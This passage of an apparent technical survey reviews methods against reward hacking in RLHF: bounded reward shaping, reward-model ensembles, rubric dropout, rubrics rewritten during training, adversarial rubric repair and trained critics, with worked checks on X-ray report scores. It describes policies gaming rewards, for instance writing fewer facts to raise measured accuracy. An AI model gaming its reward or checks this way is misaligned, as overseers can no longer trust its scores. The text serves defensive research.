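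*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) limits the value of very high scores. Its reward is the probability, according to a reward model, that the output is better than a reference output. An output that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 4 points above gets 0.98, so the policy gains little from pushing the score further. Chamfer distance and soft F1 already have an upper limit, so this helps mainly with learned reward models.

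### Do several scorers make fewer mistakes?

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) found that cautious ensembles always reduced over-optimisation in PPO, and that adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. These tests used a larger reward model in place of human judgement.

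*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* notes that ensembles can keep errors that their members share. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for random errors, averaging four reward models with independent errors raises the share of the score gain that reflects real quality from 50% to 80% when quality and error vary equally. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises only to 62%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%.

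An ensemble of set distances wouldn't correct their worst error, because they all make it. The lowest of the Chamfer, Hausdorff and Hungarian-NN rewards is 0.60 for B, which omits the effusion, and 0.95 for C, which denies it. Using several encoders probably wouldn't help either, because Cao tested nine on one sentence and all of them placed it very close to its negation. Taking the lower of the Chamfer reward and the X-ray rubric score ranks B above C, with scores of 0.75 and 0.45. An ensemble therefore needs to combine different kinds of scores, as RadCliQ does.

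*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes an alternative to ensembles. It trains a reward model to give low scores to the outputs that a policy selects for their high reward, while still fitting the human preference data.

### Rubrics that change during training

Rubric Dropout leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. It scores all outputs in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Dropping criteria doesn't change which outputs the reward favours on average, but it adds noise, mostly for outputs whose advantage depends on a single criterion. This noise should slow the learning of shortcuts that satisfy only that criterion.

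These are the stronger judge's scores for the model with eight billion parameters, in per cent:

| Test | Criteria dropped | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better model on both tests than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when nobody can afford the independent judge needed to find the peak. On medical prompts, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, and giving more weight to the criteria on which outputs differed most was worse still. These results come from one run per condition.

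A rubric may state the same requirement twice. If each criterion is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both copies are dropped only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores. Neither form of dropout can be applied directly to Chamfer distance, because removing a finding from the reference would make a correct sentence about it look unsupported.

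*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only the criteria that every output in a group already meets in full, since these no longer affect the advantages. A language model compares the outputs and writes up to three new criteria, and the judge rescores the same outputs before the update. In one example, eight scripts all covered the required plot elements. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues, and the scripts' scores then differed.

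They trained a four-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and averaged the results over four random seeds. The score on 596 new requests was 63.7 before training, 72.0 with fixed rubrics, 74.0 when new criteria described desirable qualities, and 75.8 when new criteria targeted flaws. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' suggestion that rubrics reward too much for what an answer contains and penalise too little for its faults.

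GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and marked the final test, so it may have favoured its own preferences. The human comparison is more convincing, though small. Raters compared 60 pairs of scripts and preferred the script from the changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubrics in 13, with no clear winner in nine. The policy also learns to meet new criteria. When Tian and colleagues checked 846 of them in the second pass through the data, 24.5% were already met in full by every output.

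### Attacking the reward on purpose

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, the answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. A separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then repairs the rubric, and the verifier checks that the bad answer no longer gets full marks. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

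The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. When the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, the figure was only 71.7%. In GRPO training on 2,000 queries, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies. The lead held when the evaluation corrected for length and style, which Yang and colleagues call indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They did not track an independent score during training.

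The attacks can also continue during training. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic alongside the policy. For each output, the critic selects one claim that is probably wrong, and an external validator checks it. The policy gets the reward if the claim is correct, and the critic gets it if the claim is wrong.

The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by an eight-billion-parameter model rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The validator was the same fact-checking program that scored the final test, so the test was not independent of the reward.

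Training the critic was important. In an experiment with a smaller model, a fixed critic led to slightly higher accuracy than a trained one (82.5% against 81.7%), but the policy achieved this by writing less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 under the trained critic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's answers with random ones, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

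For X-ray reports, a critic could pick the most doubtful sentence and a validator could compare it with the reference. They would also have to identify missing findings, or candidate B, which omits some, would get full marks.

### Checks to run before training

The designer of a set-based reward can find many of its faults in an afternoon by altering reference texts and scoring the results. This table shows the results for the X-ray report with four findings, using the same invented distances and perfect judge as before. The added fracture is at a distance of 0.4 from every sentence in the reference.

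| Altered reference | Word F1 | Chamfer | Hungarian-Pen, α = 0.1 | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Duplicated: the whole report twice | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Truncated: the opacity is missing | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Padded: "There is a rib fracture" added | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Negated: the effusion is denied | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

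A radiologist would probably rank the duplicated report second, because it is tedious but accurate, and rank the negated report below the truncated one. No score in the table passes every check. Word F1 and Hungarian-Pen rank the duplicated report last. Chamfer distance ranks the negated report above the truncated one, and the rubric gives full marks to the report with the invented fracture. Taking the lower of the Chamfer and rubric scores puts the negated report last, but the invented fracture still lowers the score by only 0.04.

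The designer should repeat this test on many references, including very short ones, and combine alterations, because repeating true sentences can dilute the penalty for a false one. The test should also include paraphrases and swaps of left and right. Experts should rank the altered texts without seeing the scores. The designer should then calculate how often the reward agrees with the experts, separately for each kind of alteration. With five kinds in equal numbers, a reward that gets every negation wrong and everything else right still agrees with the experts 80% of the time overall.

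Altered references cover only the mistakes the designer thinks of. To find others, the designer can sample 64 reports per image from the starting policy and ask an expert to read the highest-scoring one. In the best-of-N example, where C is rare but often scores highest, the highest-scoring reports for 20 images would include about nine false denials, while 20 reports chosen at random would have only an 18% chance of including any.
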